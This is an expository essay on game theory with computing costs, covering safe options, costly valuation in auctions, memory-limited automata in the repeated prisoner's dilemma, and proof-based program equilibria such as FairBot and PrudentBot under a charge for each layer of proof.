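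Suppose also that if Ann guesses, Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. If she takes the sure payoff, a third party pays it and Bob gets 0.

| Cost of learning | Ann's choice | Ann | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learn and guess | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | learn and guess | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 0.7 | take the sure payoff | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A small charge leaves Ann and Bob jointly worse off, because Ann still pays it to take 1 from Bob. If the charge is above 0.6, she stops taking from Bob and collects 0.4 from outside instead, which makes them jointly better off, although Ann never gains from a charge of any size.

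Bob can keep Ann from guessing without being perfectly unpredictable, as long as he shows heads with a probability *q* between 0.3 and 0.7. Guessing heads is worth 2*q* − 1, which is below the safe payoff of 0.4 when *q* is below 0.7, and by symmetry guessing tails is worth less than 0.4 when *q* is above 0.3. At *q* = 0.9 a blind guess earns 0.8, so Ann rejects the safe option, and she learns the answer before guessing only if doing so reduces her payoff by less than 0.2.

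If Bob has to pay to randomise, the game has no equilibrium at any positive *c*, even with the safe option. As in costly rock-paper-scissors, Bob does better by always showing one side, whatever Ann's program does. Ann's best response is then to guess that side without paying to look, which gives Bob a reason to switch. If looking is free, there is an equilibrium in which Ann always looks and Bob always shows heads, since he loses whichever side he shows.

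### What makes safety attractive

Even perfect knowledge of the opponent's move adds little if the best payoff is only slightly higher than the safe one, and computing may not provide that knowledge if the opponent is hard to predict. Suppose Ann can buy only a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Acting on it earns her 0.6 on average before costs, so with *s* = 0.4 she should pay at most 0.2 for it. If a wrong guess loses 9 instead of 1, even a free forecast must be right more than 94% of the time before she should act on it.

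A safe choice can also take less analysis to justify. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) considers a player who can choose Safe, worth 0, or Risky, after which the opponent picks a reply that gives the player either 1 or −1. She can show that Safe is right by finding one reply that gives her −1, but to show that Risky is right she has to check every reply the opponent might make. She may also choose Safe before finishing the analysis, for instance because her time is running out.

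In Seven's model, both players can prepare while one of them thinks, so delay may be harmful even though thinking does not directly reduce a player's payoff. In one example, a player needs two periods to prepare an attack worth 1, but if she thinks for three, her opponent will have a defence ready. She should attack after exactly two periods, because before then she can only play Safe, and afterwards the attack is no better than Safe.

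Where no option has a certain payoff, a player can still look for the strategy with the highest guaranteed minimum payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that finding this strategy requires only the player's own payoffs and can be done efficiently. By contrast, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a mixed Nash equilibrium, even with two players.

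Sometimes a player can guarantee as much as the expected payoff in equilibrium. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) studies two users who each send a message over a fast line or a slow one. Suppose a user alone on the fast line gets 6, a user alone on the slow line gets 4, and users who share a line each get half. In the mixed equilibrium, each user takes the fast line 80% of the time and gets 3.6 on average. A user who takes it only 40% of the time is guaranteed the same average whatever the other does, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 3.2.

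Tennenholtz proves that the two payoffs are equal in a broad class of games with two players and two actions each, provided that the safest strategy is mixed. With many users sharing the lines, a safe strategy can guarantee about 8/9 of an equilibrium payoff. But the two-user game also has equilibria in which one user always takes the fast line and gets 6, while the other always takes the slow line and gets 4, so users who can coordinate do better than the guarantee.

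Two safe players can even do better than two players at an equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give an example in which both players face the same payoffs, so the table shows only what a player earns from each of its own actions:

| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Play y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Play z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The safest action is z, which always earns at least 4. If both players choose z, they get 6 each, whereas the only pure-strategy equilibrium gives them 5 each. A player who knows that the other will choose z can reply with x and get 7 instead of 6, which also raises the other player's payoff to 8. But if finding this out lowers the player's payoff by more than 1, it is better to stay with z.

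Such games are not rare, but playing safe is not better in general. In games with two actions each, two players who play safe can never both do better than they would in every equilibrium. Across all symmetric three-action games of the kind in the table, Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that neither rule does better on balance.

### When an opponent can exploit safety

A player who settles for a guaranteed minimum can be exploited when the opponent gains by pushing the player down to it. In one version of Hawk-Dove, two players get 2 each if both yield and 0 each if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 3 and the other gets 1. Yielding therefore guarantees at least 1. If both yield, they do better than in the mixed equilibrium, where each fights half the time and gets 1.5 on average. But a player who expects the other to yield will fight, which leaves the one who yields with only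 the guaranteed 1.

A sure payoff can limit what a player gets if the opponent knows how much it is. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models two delivery companies that can each plan their own routes or save mileage by pooling their vehicles. The best routes are too hard to find exactly, so each company runs a program that improves a plan the longer it runs. Computation is free but limited to a fixed number of steps before a deadline. Each company can use its steps on its own plan, the other company's plan or a joint one. At the deadline, one company offers the other a fixed payment for pooling. If the other refuses, each carries out its own plan, and the value of that plan is its fallback.

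The company that receives the offer should spend every step on its own plan, whatever the proposer does, because a better fallback raises the lowest payment it will accept and nothing else it computes can help it. Suppose the receiver reaches a fallback of 40, and the proposer can use its steps to reach either a fallback of 45 or a joint plan worth 100. The proposer works on the joint plan, offers 40 and keeps 60. If the joint plan were worth only 80, the proposer would keep 40, which is less than its fallback of 45, so it would work on its own plan instead. The receiver gets 40 either way, because its fallback guarantees that much and the proposer has no reason to offer more.

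This calculation assumes that both companies know in advance how good each plan will become. If they don't, the proposer may switch which plan it works on as results come in, and may work on the receiver's plan to estimate what the receiver will accept. If neither company knows which of them will make the offer, each has to divide its effort between a fallback, which helps if it receives the offer, and the joint plan, which helps if it makes the offer. In some of these games the only equilibrium is mixed, so neither company can be sure what the other is computing.

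Larson and Sandholm later used the term *deliberation equilibrium* for a situation in which no player can gain by changing what it computes, how it bargains or bids, or both. Finding such an equilibrium can take a lot of computing. When results are uncertain and the proposer is known, the time bound for their method grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. The model omits the work the companies do in this planning, just as machine games omit the work of choosing a program.

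### Auctions in which bidders must work out what to bid

In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For bidders who know what the item is worth to them, bidding exactly that value is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so they don't need to predict anyone else's bid.

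This changes if finding the value has a cost. Suppose Ann can make 10 from a delivery contract, but only after planning that costs her 3. If Bob bids 4, she gains 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 by planning and bidding. If he bids 9, she loses 2 and would have done better by staying out for a sure 0. Her best choice now depends on his bid, so she no longer has a dominant strategy.

She may even have reason to work on Bob's problem. If his two bids are equally likely, planning and bidding earns her 0.5 on average. If she can first learn his value at a cost of *k*, she bids only when it is 4 and expects 1.5 − *k*, which is better whenever *k* is below 1. Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, call working on a rival's problem strong strategic computation, and show that it can occur in equilibrium in Vickrey auctions and in ordinary auctions with rising bids. If computing is instead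 free until a deadline, bidders in either kind of auction work only on their own valuations.

Larson and Sandholm's *Miscomputing Ratio* finds that bidders with private computation costs compute only if their cost is below some cutoff. Suppose two bidders could each reach a value of 10 by computing, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If both compute, they both bid 10, and each loses its computation cost. If only one computes, that bidder wins and pays nothing for the item. A bidder whose rival computes half the time therefore expects to gain 5 before computation costs and should compute only if its cost is below 5. Each bidder's cost is below 5 half the time, so a cutoff of 5 for both is an equilibrium.

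Charging for computation can make the bidders jointly better off. Suppose computing is free up to a deadline and lets one bidder reach a value of 10 and the other 8. The first wins and pays 8, so the bidders gain 2 between them. If computing costs each of them 1, the second bidder stays out because it can't win, and the first gets the item for nothing and keeps 9. But the bidders' gain comes from the seller, who loses 8, so the total for all three falls from 10 to 9 unless someone collects the charge. The charge must also be small. A charge of 3 would create a second equilibrium, in which the bidder who values the item less computes and wins while the other stays out.

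### Avoiding only the worst reply

Players might hope to save computation by avoiding their worst response instead of finding their best one. A worst response is an action that does strictly worse than every alternative, given what the others do. In the coin game, Ann can avoid it without computing by taking the sure 0.4, which is better than a wrong guess whichever side is up.

Finding an outcome in which every player in a large game avoids their worst response can be much harder. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether such an outcome exists is NP-complete when players choose definite actions. The problem is therefore as hard as deciding whether the game has a Nash equilibrium in definite actions, and no polynomial-time method can solve it for every game unless P = NP. The result applies to games with many players whose payoffs are given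 by a short set of rules instead of a full table.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a game. Players form groups of *m*, numbered 1 to *m*, and each chooses a number from 0 to *m* − 1. A player's payoff is the remainder when its own number plus the sum of its group's choices is divided by *m*. With three players whose choices sum to 4, for instance, the payoffs are 2, 0 and 1. Whatever the group chooses, exactly one member gets 0. That member would do better with any other choice, unless the choices of all the groups together represent a solution to the puzzle, in which case everyone gets a bonus. So an outcome in which nobody makes their worst response exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

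Finding an outcome in which no player chooses its worst response can be hard even when such an outcome is guaranteed to exist. In potential games, where a single shared quantity tracks each player's gain from changing its action, this is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. The problem is easier in some games where each player has many actions and interacts with only a few others.

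Requiring less of each player therefore doesn't generally make an outcome easier to find, but exempting some players does. If everyone has ten actions and chooses at random, each player avoids their worst response at least 90% of the time. Ahunbay and colleagues show that a fast randomised method can find an outcome in which 90% of players avoid their worst response, but that guaranteeing this for any larger share is NP-hard. If players must instead play a best response, the limit is 10% of them.

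A player who knows the others' actions can find her best reply by comparing her own payoffs. The hard part is finding a choice for every player such that each is a best reply to the others. A player who takes a safe option doesn't need to solve that problem, because its guarantee holds whatever the others do.

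## Theory: repeated games in which memory costs something

Players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish betrayal, but only if their programs respond to what happened earlier. Limiting memory, or lowering a player's payoff for using it, can therefore help cooperation by stopping a player from counting the rounds and betraying its partner in the last one. It can also harm cooperation by leading a player to give up the ability to punish.

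### Working back from the last round

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players know that they will play exactly *N* rounds, and they see each other's move after each one. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

No rounds follow round *N*, so the players have no reason to cooperate in it, and both defect. Since they will defect in round *N* whatever happens before it, they gain nothing by cooperating in round *N* − 1 and defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Every Nash equilibrium of this game produces constant defection. Over ten rounds each player gets −30, although both could have had 30. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

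A strategy for the repeated game must specify a move after every possible history. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that the number of strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He and others instead restrict players to finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always defecting takes one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, takes two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

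### Machines too small to count

Suppose both players use tit for tat and so cooperate throughout. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for *N* − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which gains 2. A player who defects earlier also gains 2, but loses at least 6 in the next round, when the opponent retaliates.

An automaton needs *N* states to defect only in the last round of an *N*-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. Tit for tat cooperates until the automaton defects, so an automaton that returns to an earlier state before defecting will keep repeating its cooperative moves. It therefore needs *N* − 1 different cooperating states and one defecting state. If both players must use fewer than *N* states, neither can defect only in the last round, and tit for tat is an equilibrium. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes Neyman's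 1985 result in these terms.

Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers much larger automata. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *N* is large enough and both automata have between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*^*k* states, some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/*k* of the payoff from constant cooperation. With *k* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range runs from ten states to a billion, although the theorem doesn't give the minimum number of rounds. A machine with a billion states can count to 1,000, so tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium, and the players need a strategy that uses up the memory they could otherwise count with.

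The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline such a strategy, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis described in 1994. Each player starts with a random sequence of *d* moves, its "business card". The players spend the next *d* rounds evening out any difference in score. They then cooperate for a while, show that they remember both cards by playing a combination of them, and repeat these two steps until the game ends. If either makes a wrong move, the other defects from then on.

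There are 2^*d* possible cards of *d* moves, and a player needs at least one state for each card it might have to remember, so twenty moves are enough to fill a million states. The cards therefore take up only a small part of the game unless the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Halpern's survey, *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports that constant defection is the only equilibrium once both automata have at least 2^(*N*−1) states.

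Halpern and Pass doubt that such elaborate strategies explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that the pattern collapses under any noise. A single mistaken move would set off permanent punishment. The tit-for-tat equilibrium is simpler, but it assumes that players cannot count to *N*, which is hard to believe of people playing ten rounds.

A memory limit does not guarantee cooperation, since constant defection remains an equilibrium. Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that in long two-player games, if at least one player's memory limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs come to include almost every feasible combination that gives both players at least what they can guarantee themselves.

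Extra memory can also help a player predict its opponent, but the player needs a great deal of it. Suppose Ann plays repeated matching pennies using an automaton with *n* states. She can choose a random sequence of *n* moves and repeat it forever. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that, for large *n*, Bob gains almost nothing on average unless his number of states grows exponentially with *n*. With somewhat more than 2^*n* states, he can try possible sequences until he finds one that fits Ann's moves, and win every round after that.

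### When every state has a price

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a game that never ends. In every round, each player pays a fee for every state in its automaton, including states it doesn't use. The fee is so small that it affects a player's choice only between automata that earn the same average payoff. Without the fee, the threat of punishment can easily sustain cooperation, because there is no last round.

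If Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat automata, they cooperate forever and never enter their defecting states. Ann can delete her defecting state and earn the same payoff with one state instead of two. But her automaton then always cooperates, so Bob's best response is to defect in every round. As long as the threat of punishment works, the players never use the punishment state, so each would rather have a smaller automaton without it. Rubinstein compares this to the way social institutions and human abilities decay when people don't use them regularly.

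He looks for pairs of automata that neither player would want to replace at any point during play. This requirement rules out permanent cooperation. The players either always defect or settle into a cycle in which one cooperates while the other defects, with the roles changing over time. In the simplest such cycle, the players alternate roles and each uses two states. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other cooperates. Both states are in regular use, so neither player would benefit from deleting one.

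Permanent cooperation becomes possible again if players choose their automata once, at the start. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) shows that the players' average payoffs in equilibrium are then either a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or a mixture of the two outcomes in which only one of them defects. Many other combinations are equilibria when states are free, but even the smallest fee rules them out, which Rubinstein and Abreu call a "striking discontinuity".

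Cooperation survives because players can use their punishment states at the start of the game. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, call this a password and calculate how high the fee per state can be before it stops working. Suppose that in each round both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Both players defect twice and then cooperate for good, and if either departs from this sequence, the other restarts it. Each player's automaton has three states, so with a fee of λ per state, each player averages 2 − 3λ.

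A player who always defects against this automaton gets 1, 1 and 3 over and over, an average of 5/3, and pays for only one state. The password is therefore stable as long as

2 − 3λ ≥ 5/3 − λ, or λ ≤ 1/6.

Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of automata can sustain permanent cooperation at a higher fee. Alternating is stable up to a fee of 1/2, and above 1 only constant defection is stable. They conjecture that constant defection is also the only stable behavior between 1/2 and 1, and computer searches over small automata support this.

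With these payoffs, raising the fee can reduce each player's net payoff by more than the added fees. At a fee of 0.1, the password leaves each player with 1.7. At 0.3, the password is no longer stable, and alternating leaves each with 0.9. The password would have left each with 1.1 at that fee if it had remained stable.

The restriction to the two diagonals also depends on how players choose their automata. Hernández and Solan (2014) prove in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if memory is costly and players can use mixed automata, which involve randomising, the full range of equilibrium payoffs is possible again.

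### Tit for tat and the cost of counting

Halpern and Pass return to a game with a known last round. They subtract at least α from the payoff of any program that uses memory, and nothing from the payoffs of other programs. Each round, a program receives the opponent's previous move as an input, so tit for tat, which only repeats its input, needs no memory. A payoff of *r* in round *m* is worth δ^*m* *r*, where δ is a discount factor below 1. Both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium if δ is above 0.5, the number of rounds *N* is greater than 2, and α is at least 2δ^*N*.

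To see why, suppose Bob uses tit for tat and Ann considers a program with memory. If she first defects in an early round *k*, she gains 2δ^*k*, but Bob defects in the next round. If she defects again, she gets −3 instead of 3. If she goes back to cooperating, she gets −5, and can win back at most 2 of the 8 she loses by defecting in the last round. Either way, she ends up worse off by at least

6δ^(*k*+1) − 2δ^*k* = 2δ^*k*(3δ − 1),

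which is positive whenever δ is above 1/3. So the best she can do is cooperate until the last round and then defect, when Bob can no longer retaliate. This gains her 2δ^*N*, which is no more than the charge for memory.

She needs memory for this because her input is "cooperated" in every round from the second to the last. Without a counter, her program cannot tell round *N* from round 2.

A program without memory could still defect at random and hope to do so in the last round. Let *p* be the probability that its first defection comes in round *N*. A first defection in round *N* − 1 is at least as likely, because the program has the same input there and reaches that round first. Earlier defections only add to the loss, so Ann's expected gain is at most

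2*p*δ^*N* − *p*(6δ^*N* − 2δ^(*N*−1)) = *p*δ^(*N*−1)(2 − 4δ).

This is never positive when δ is above 0.5, so no program does better than tit for tat. With only two rounds the proof fails, because a program can cooperate when it has no input and defect when its input is "cooperated". It then defects only in the last round and uses no memory.

For δ = 0.9, the charge that is needed falls quickly as the game gets longer:

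| Rounds | Charge needed (2δ^*N*) | Each player's total from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.46 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 17.6 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 26.9 |

The minimum charge falls as the game gets longer because players discount a distant last round more heavily. The difficulty of counting to 50 does not affect it. The charge must therefore be higher for more patient players. With δ = 0.99, it must be at least 1.21 for a game of 50 rounds. Without discounting, defecting in the last round gains 2 however long the game is, so Halpern and Pass instead assume that the cost of memory grows without limit as the game gets longer.

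Neither player incurs the memory charge in this equilibrium, because tit for tat uses no memory. Over ten rounds with δ = 0.9, each player gets 17.6, compared with −17.6 if both always defect. But constant defection also needs no memory and is still an equilibrium, so the charge makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Halpern and Pass note that cooperation lasts almost to the end even if only one player is charged. Suppose memory is costly for Ann and free for Bob. Ann plays tit for tat, and Bob does the same until he defects in the last round. Over ten rounds Ann gets 14.8 and Bob gets 18.3. The charge on Ann must be higher than before, because a counter would now be worth more to her. She could gain 2 by defecting in round 9, before Bob does, and another 2 by defecting in round 10 instead of cooperating with a defector. After discounting, these gains are worth 1.47, about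 twice the 0.70 that was enough when both players were charged.

### Discounting computing time

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) discount payoffs for the time spent computing, in games where each player moves only once. If a program runs for *t* steps, they multiply its payoff by (1 − ε)^*t*. A player with a faster computer has a smaller ε, because each step takes less time.

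In their main example, Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because he can compute for as long as he needs. When time reduces payoffs, he may do better by giving up immediately and taking the guaranteed payoff of 1.

Fortnow and Santhanam set Alice's discount rate at ε and Bob's at the smaller ε^*c*, with *c* above 1, and let ε shrink towards zero, as it would if computers kept getting faster. They call a pair of programs a uniform equilibrium if any gain from switching to another fixed program vanishes in the limit. If a program can factor numbers in polynomial time on average, then for large enough *c* Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends a random number slightly shorter than 1/ε digits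 and Bob gives up. Producing the number takes Alice about one step per digit, which barely reduces her payoff, while factoring it would take Bob more steps than the prize is worth. In another equilibrium Alice sends the number 2 and Bob factors it, but Alice moves first and can choose the equilibrium she prefers.

Discounting can also create an equilibrium in which both players end up with nothing. In the Largest Integer game, each player names a number, and the larger number wins 100, or the players split it if they tie. The standard game has no equilibrium, since a player can always name a larger number. With discounting it has one, in which the players spend so long producing huge numbers that their payoffs fall to zero. A player who is going to lose gets nothing anyway, so it loses nothing by computing for longer.

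In games with finitely many actions, a vanishing discount on time changes much less than Rubinstein's vanishing fee on states. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that the discount preserves every Nash equilibrium of such a game, including mutual defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs in the limit. The two results differ partly because a uniform equilibrium allows players to have profitable deviations if the gains shrink to zero, whereas Rubinstein's players delete a state however little they save.

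### Memory, switching or time

Whether cooperation survives depends on which resource is scarce for real players, and none of these proofs establishes that. Tit for tat is an equilibrium for Halpern and Pass because their programs receive the opponent's last move without using memory. Rubinstein's automata need a second state to respond to that move, so a player facing tit for tat does better by always cooperating, which takes only one state. Muhammad and Joseph cite a 1990 result by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram that players defect in every round when more complicated transitions between states also count toward an automaton's complexity.

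A penalty for changing state has a different effect, because two tit-for-tat automata that cooperate never leave their first state. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* (1996) reports simulations in which cooperation broke down under a penalty on the automata's size, but not under a penalty on frequent switching between states.

Alice's advantage in the factoring game similarly depends on discounting payoffs for computation time but not for program size. If Bob can use a different program for each discount rate, he can build in a table of the numbers Alice might send and their factors. Looking up an answer takes little time, so Alice can no longer win in equilibrium. But the table grows exponentially with 1/ε. Fortnow and Santhanam show that if Bob's program can grow only polynomially, Alice can win again, provided that factoring is also hard for circuits of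 polynomial size.

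## Theory: a prisoner's dilemma in which reading the other's program has a price

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither player can punish a betrayal in a later round. Mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium if each player chooses a program that reads the other's program and cooperates or defects depending on what it finds. If reading reduces a player's payoff, each player has a reason to skip it, which threatens cooperation. In a simple model of this situation, cooperation survives if players mix programs that read their opponent's program with programs that don't.

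### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both players choose CliqueBot, neither gains by switching, because CliqueBot defects against every other program. The match must be exact. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games, told Filan (2026), in *49*, that one extra space breaks it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" also breaks it.

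A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that did this to each other would never finish. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself proves. As long as PA proves only true statements about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

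FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

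The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In the notation used here, □*P* means "PA proves *P*". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □*P* → *P* ("if *P* is provable, then *P*"), then PA proves *P*. PA therefore proves □*P* → *P* only for statements it proves anyway. If *P* is a contradiction, for example, □*P* → *P* is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which Kurt Gödel showed PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

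The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence *L* that means "if PA proves *L*, then *P*". If PA proves *L*, it also proves that *L* is provable, and *P* follows from these two results. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*. If it also proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves □*L* → *P*, which is the meaning of *L*. So PA proves *L*, and therefore *P*.

Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves *P*, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can verify this from the definition of FairBot, so PA proves □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for without running the other.

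The outcome depends on which action requires the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot.

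FairBot as defined might search forever. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of up to *k* symbols, and shows that two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed this in the proof-checking software Lean. Nobody has worked out how large *k* must be for a particular proof system, and Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*.

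### The four programs

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn the 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

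FairBot passes the second test, but proving this takes more than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is PA with that assumption added, for its second test. PrudentBot and FairBot then each search for a proof that the other cooperates, and by Löb's theorem both find one. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

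The table shows how each pair plays, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The move of the program on the left comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

All four are modal programs, meaning they act only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards themselves or towards simpler modal programs. CliqueBot is not one, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave the same way. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs a third program, such as DefectBot, to test its opponents on. A modal program that considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

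### A charge for each layer of proof

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant modified this game so that each player loses ε for every level of its program's modelling depth, the number of layers of proof in its decision rule. Before this deduction, the payoffs are the usual ones: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. CooperateBot and DefectBot have depth 0, and FairBot has depth 1. PrudentBot has depth 2 because its second test requires a proof about what PA does not prove.

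If ε is below 1, unilateral optimisation undoes cooperation one step at a time:

| Opponent | Best response | Payoff | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 2 − ε | PrudentBot or DefectBot |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 | FairBot |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3 | PrudentBot or CooperateBot |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 | FairBot |

A player needs only one layer of proof to get cooperation from PrudentBot, and none to get it from FairBot. Players drop a layer of proof when it changes nothing against the opponent they face, much as Rubinstein's players delete a punishment state they never use. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in which each player chooses one of the four programs with certainty.

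Cooperation between CliqueBots does not unravel in this way. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) discounts payoffs for computing time, as Fortnow and Santhanam later did. Programs that compare code can still sustain cooperation, because the comparison is quick and a player who leaves it out to save time no longer has matching code. FairBot responds only to an opponent's behaviour, so it can cooperate with programs written in other languages, but an opponent can also stop checking without losing FairBot's cooperation.

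### An equilibrium with three programs

Players can also choose their programs at random. Suppose Bob picks CooperateBot with probability *c*, FairBot with probability *f* and PrudentBot with probability *p*, and never picks DefectBot. Ann's expected payoffs are then

- 2*c* + 2*f* = 2 − 2*p* from CooperateBot,
- 2 − ε from FairBot,
- 3*c* + 2*f* + 2*p* − 2ε = 2 + *c* − 2ε from PrudentBot.

The first two are equal when *p* = ε/2, and the last two when *c* = ε. That leaves 1 − 3ε/2 for FairBot, and all three programs earn 2 − ε. DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε, which is less as long as ε is below 1/3. If both players use these probabilities, neither can gain by switching to another of the four programs. With ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

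| Program | Probability | Payoff before charge | Charge | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| FairBot | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| PrudentBot | 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

PrudentBot recovers the charge for its second layer by exploiting CooperateBot. On average, CooperateBot loses exactly as much from meeting PrudentBot as it saves by not checking. They are the only two programs in the mixture that fail to cooperate with each other, and they meet with probability 2 × ε × ε/2 = ε², or 1% of the time when ε is 0.1. A higher charge makes PrudentBot more common, even though PrudentBot is charged the most, because skipping the check then saves more, so deterring it takes a greater chance of meeting PrudentBot.

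DefectBot guarantees a payoff of 1 without reading anything. Players who read each other's programs do better, and each earns 2 − ε, which is ε less than they could earn if reading were free. Two FairBots would also earn 2 − ε each, but either player could then gain ε by switching to CooperateBot.

### Could another program do better?

Garrabrant argues that the equilibrium among these four modal programs remains an equilibrium when players can also choose any of the infinitely many others, which isn't guaranteed in general.

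A program of depth 0 behaves like CooperateBot or DefectBot, and neither earns more than 2 − ε. A program of depth 2 or more is charged at least 2ε. Before charges, it cannot do better than PrudentBot, which gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from each of the others. No program can get more than 2 from FairBot or PrudentBot, because neither ever cooperates with a defector.

That leaves programs of depth 1. To earn more than 2 − ε, such a program would have to defect against CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate. Suppose one did. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, so PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 also proves that the program defects against CooperateBot, since proving what a depth-1 program does against CooperateBot requires only the added assumption that PA is consistent.

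If PA proved its own inconsistency, it would also prove that FairBot cooperates with everyone, because an inconsistent system contains every proof that FairBot could look for. With a single layer of proof, the program could not tell FairBot from CooperateBot and would have to treat them alike. PA+1 can formalize this reasoning, and it proves that the program treats them differently. It would therefore prove that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. But that is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem, so no such program exists.

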